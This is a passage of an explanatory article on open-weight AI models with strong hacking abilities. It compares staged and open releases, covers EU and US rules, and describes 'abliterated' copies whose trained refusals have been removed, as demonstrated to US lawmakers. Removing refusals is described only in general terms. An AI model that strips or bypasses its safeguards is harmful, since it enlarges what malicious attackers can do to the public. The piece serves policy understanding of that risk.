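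Anthropic accepts that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but Fasano and colleagues judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. By contrast, Anthropic had given trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August about open models whose hacking skills are close to the best.

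Similarly, Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, though IlSoftware.it cautions that nobody independent has certified its figures. Both companies agree that defenders need such models, but they disagree about how long defenders should have them before everyone else does. Z.ai gave defenders two weeks, which is very little time to repair software that thousands of organisations use. Anthropic can extend the head start for its own model, but only until another company publishes the weights of a model with similar ability.

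The strength of each case depends on the type of misuse. Defenders can use a hacking model to find and fix the flaws an attacker would exploit. Knowing how someone might make a pathogen does not produce a vaccine or a hospital bed, so general access to a biology model helps defenders much less. A developer could reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software flaws and withhold one with comparable ability in virology.

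### What rules ask of developers

The European Union's AI Act covers open models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. According to Tse and colleagues, the main demands on developers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, are model evaluations, adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents and protection against cyberattack. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

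Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals may raise that risk considerably. It is unclear how the rule would apply to the thousands of anonymous abliterated copies, and Tse and colleagues consider responsibility for harmful modifications an open question.

The United States had no enforceable federal rules specifically for open weights as of July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's reporting requirements for advanced models in January 2025, which left voluntary guidelines. In late April 2026, NCITE showed members of the House of Representatives what abliterated models, whose trained refusals have been removed, could do. According to WXXI News, one of the members, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, said he was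 frightened by "how readily available" the software was.
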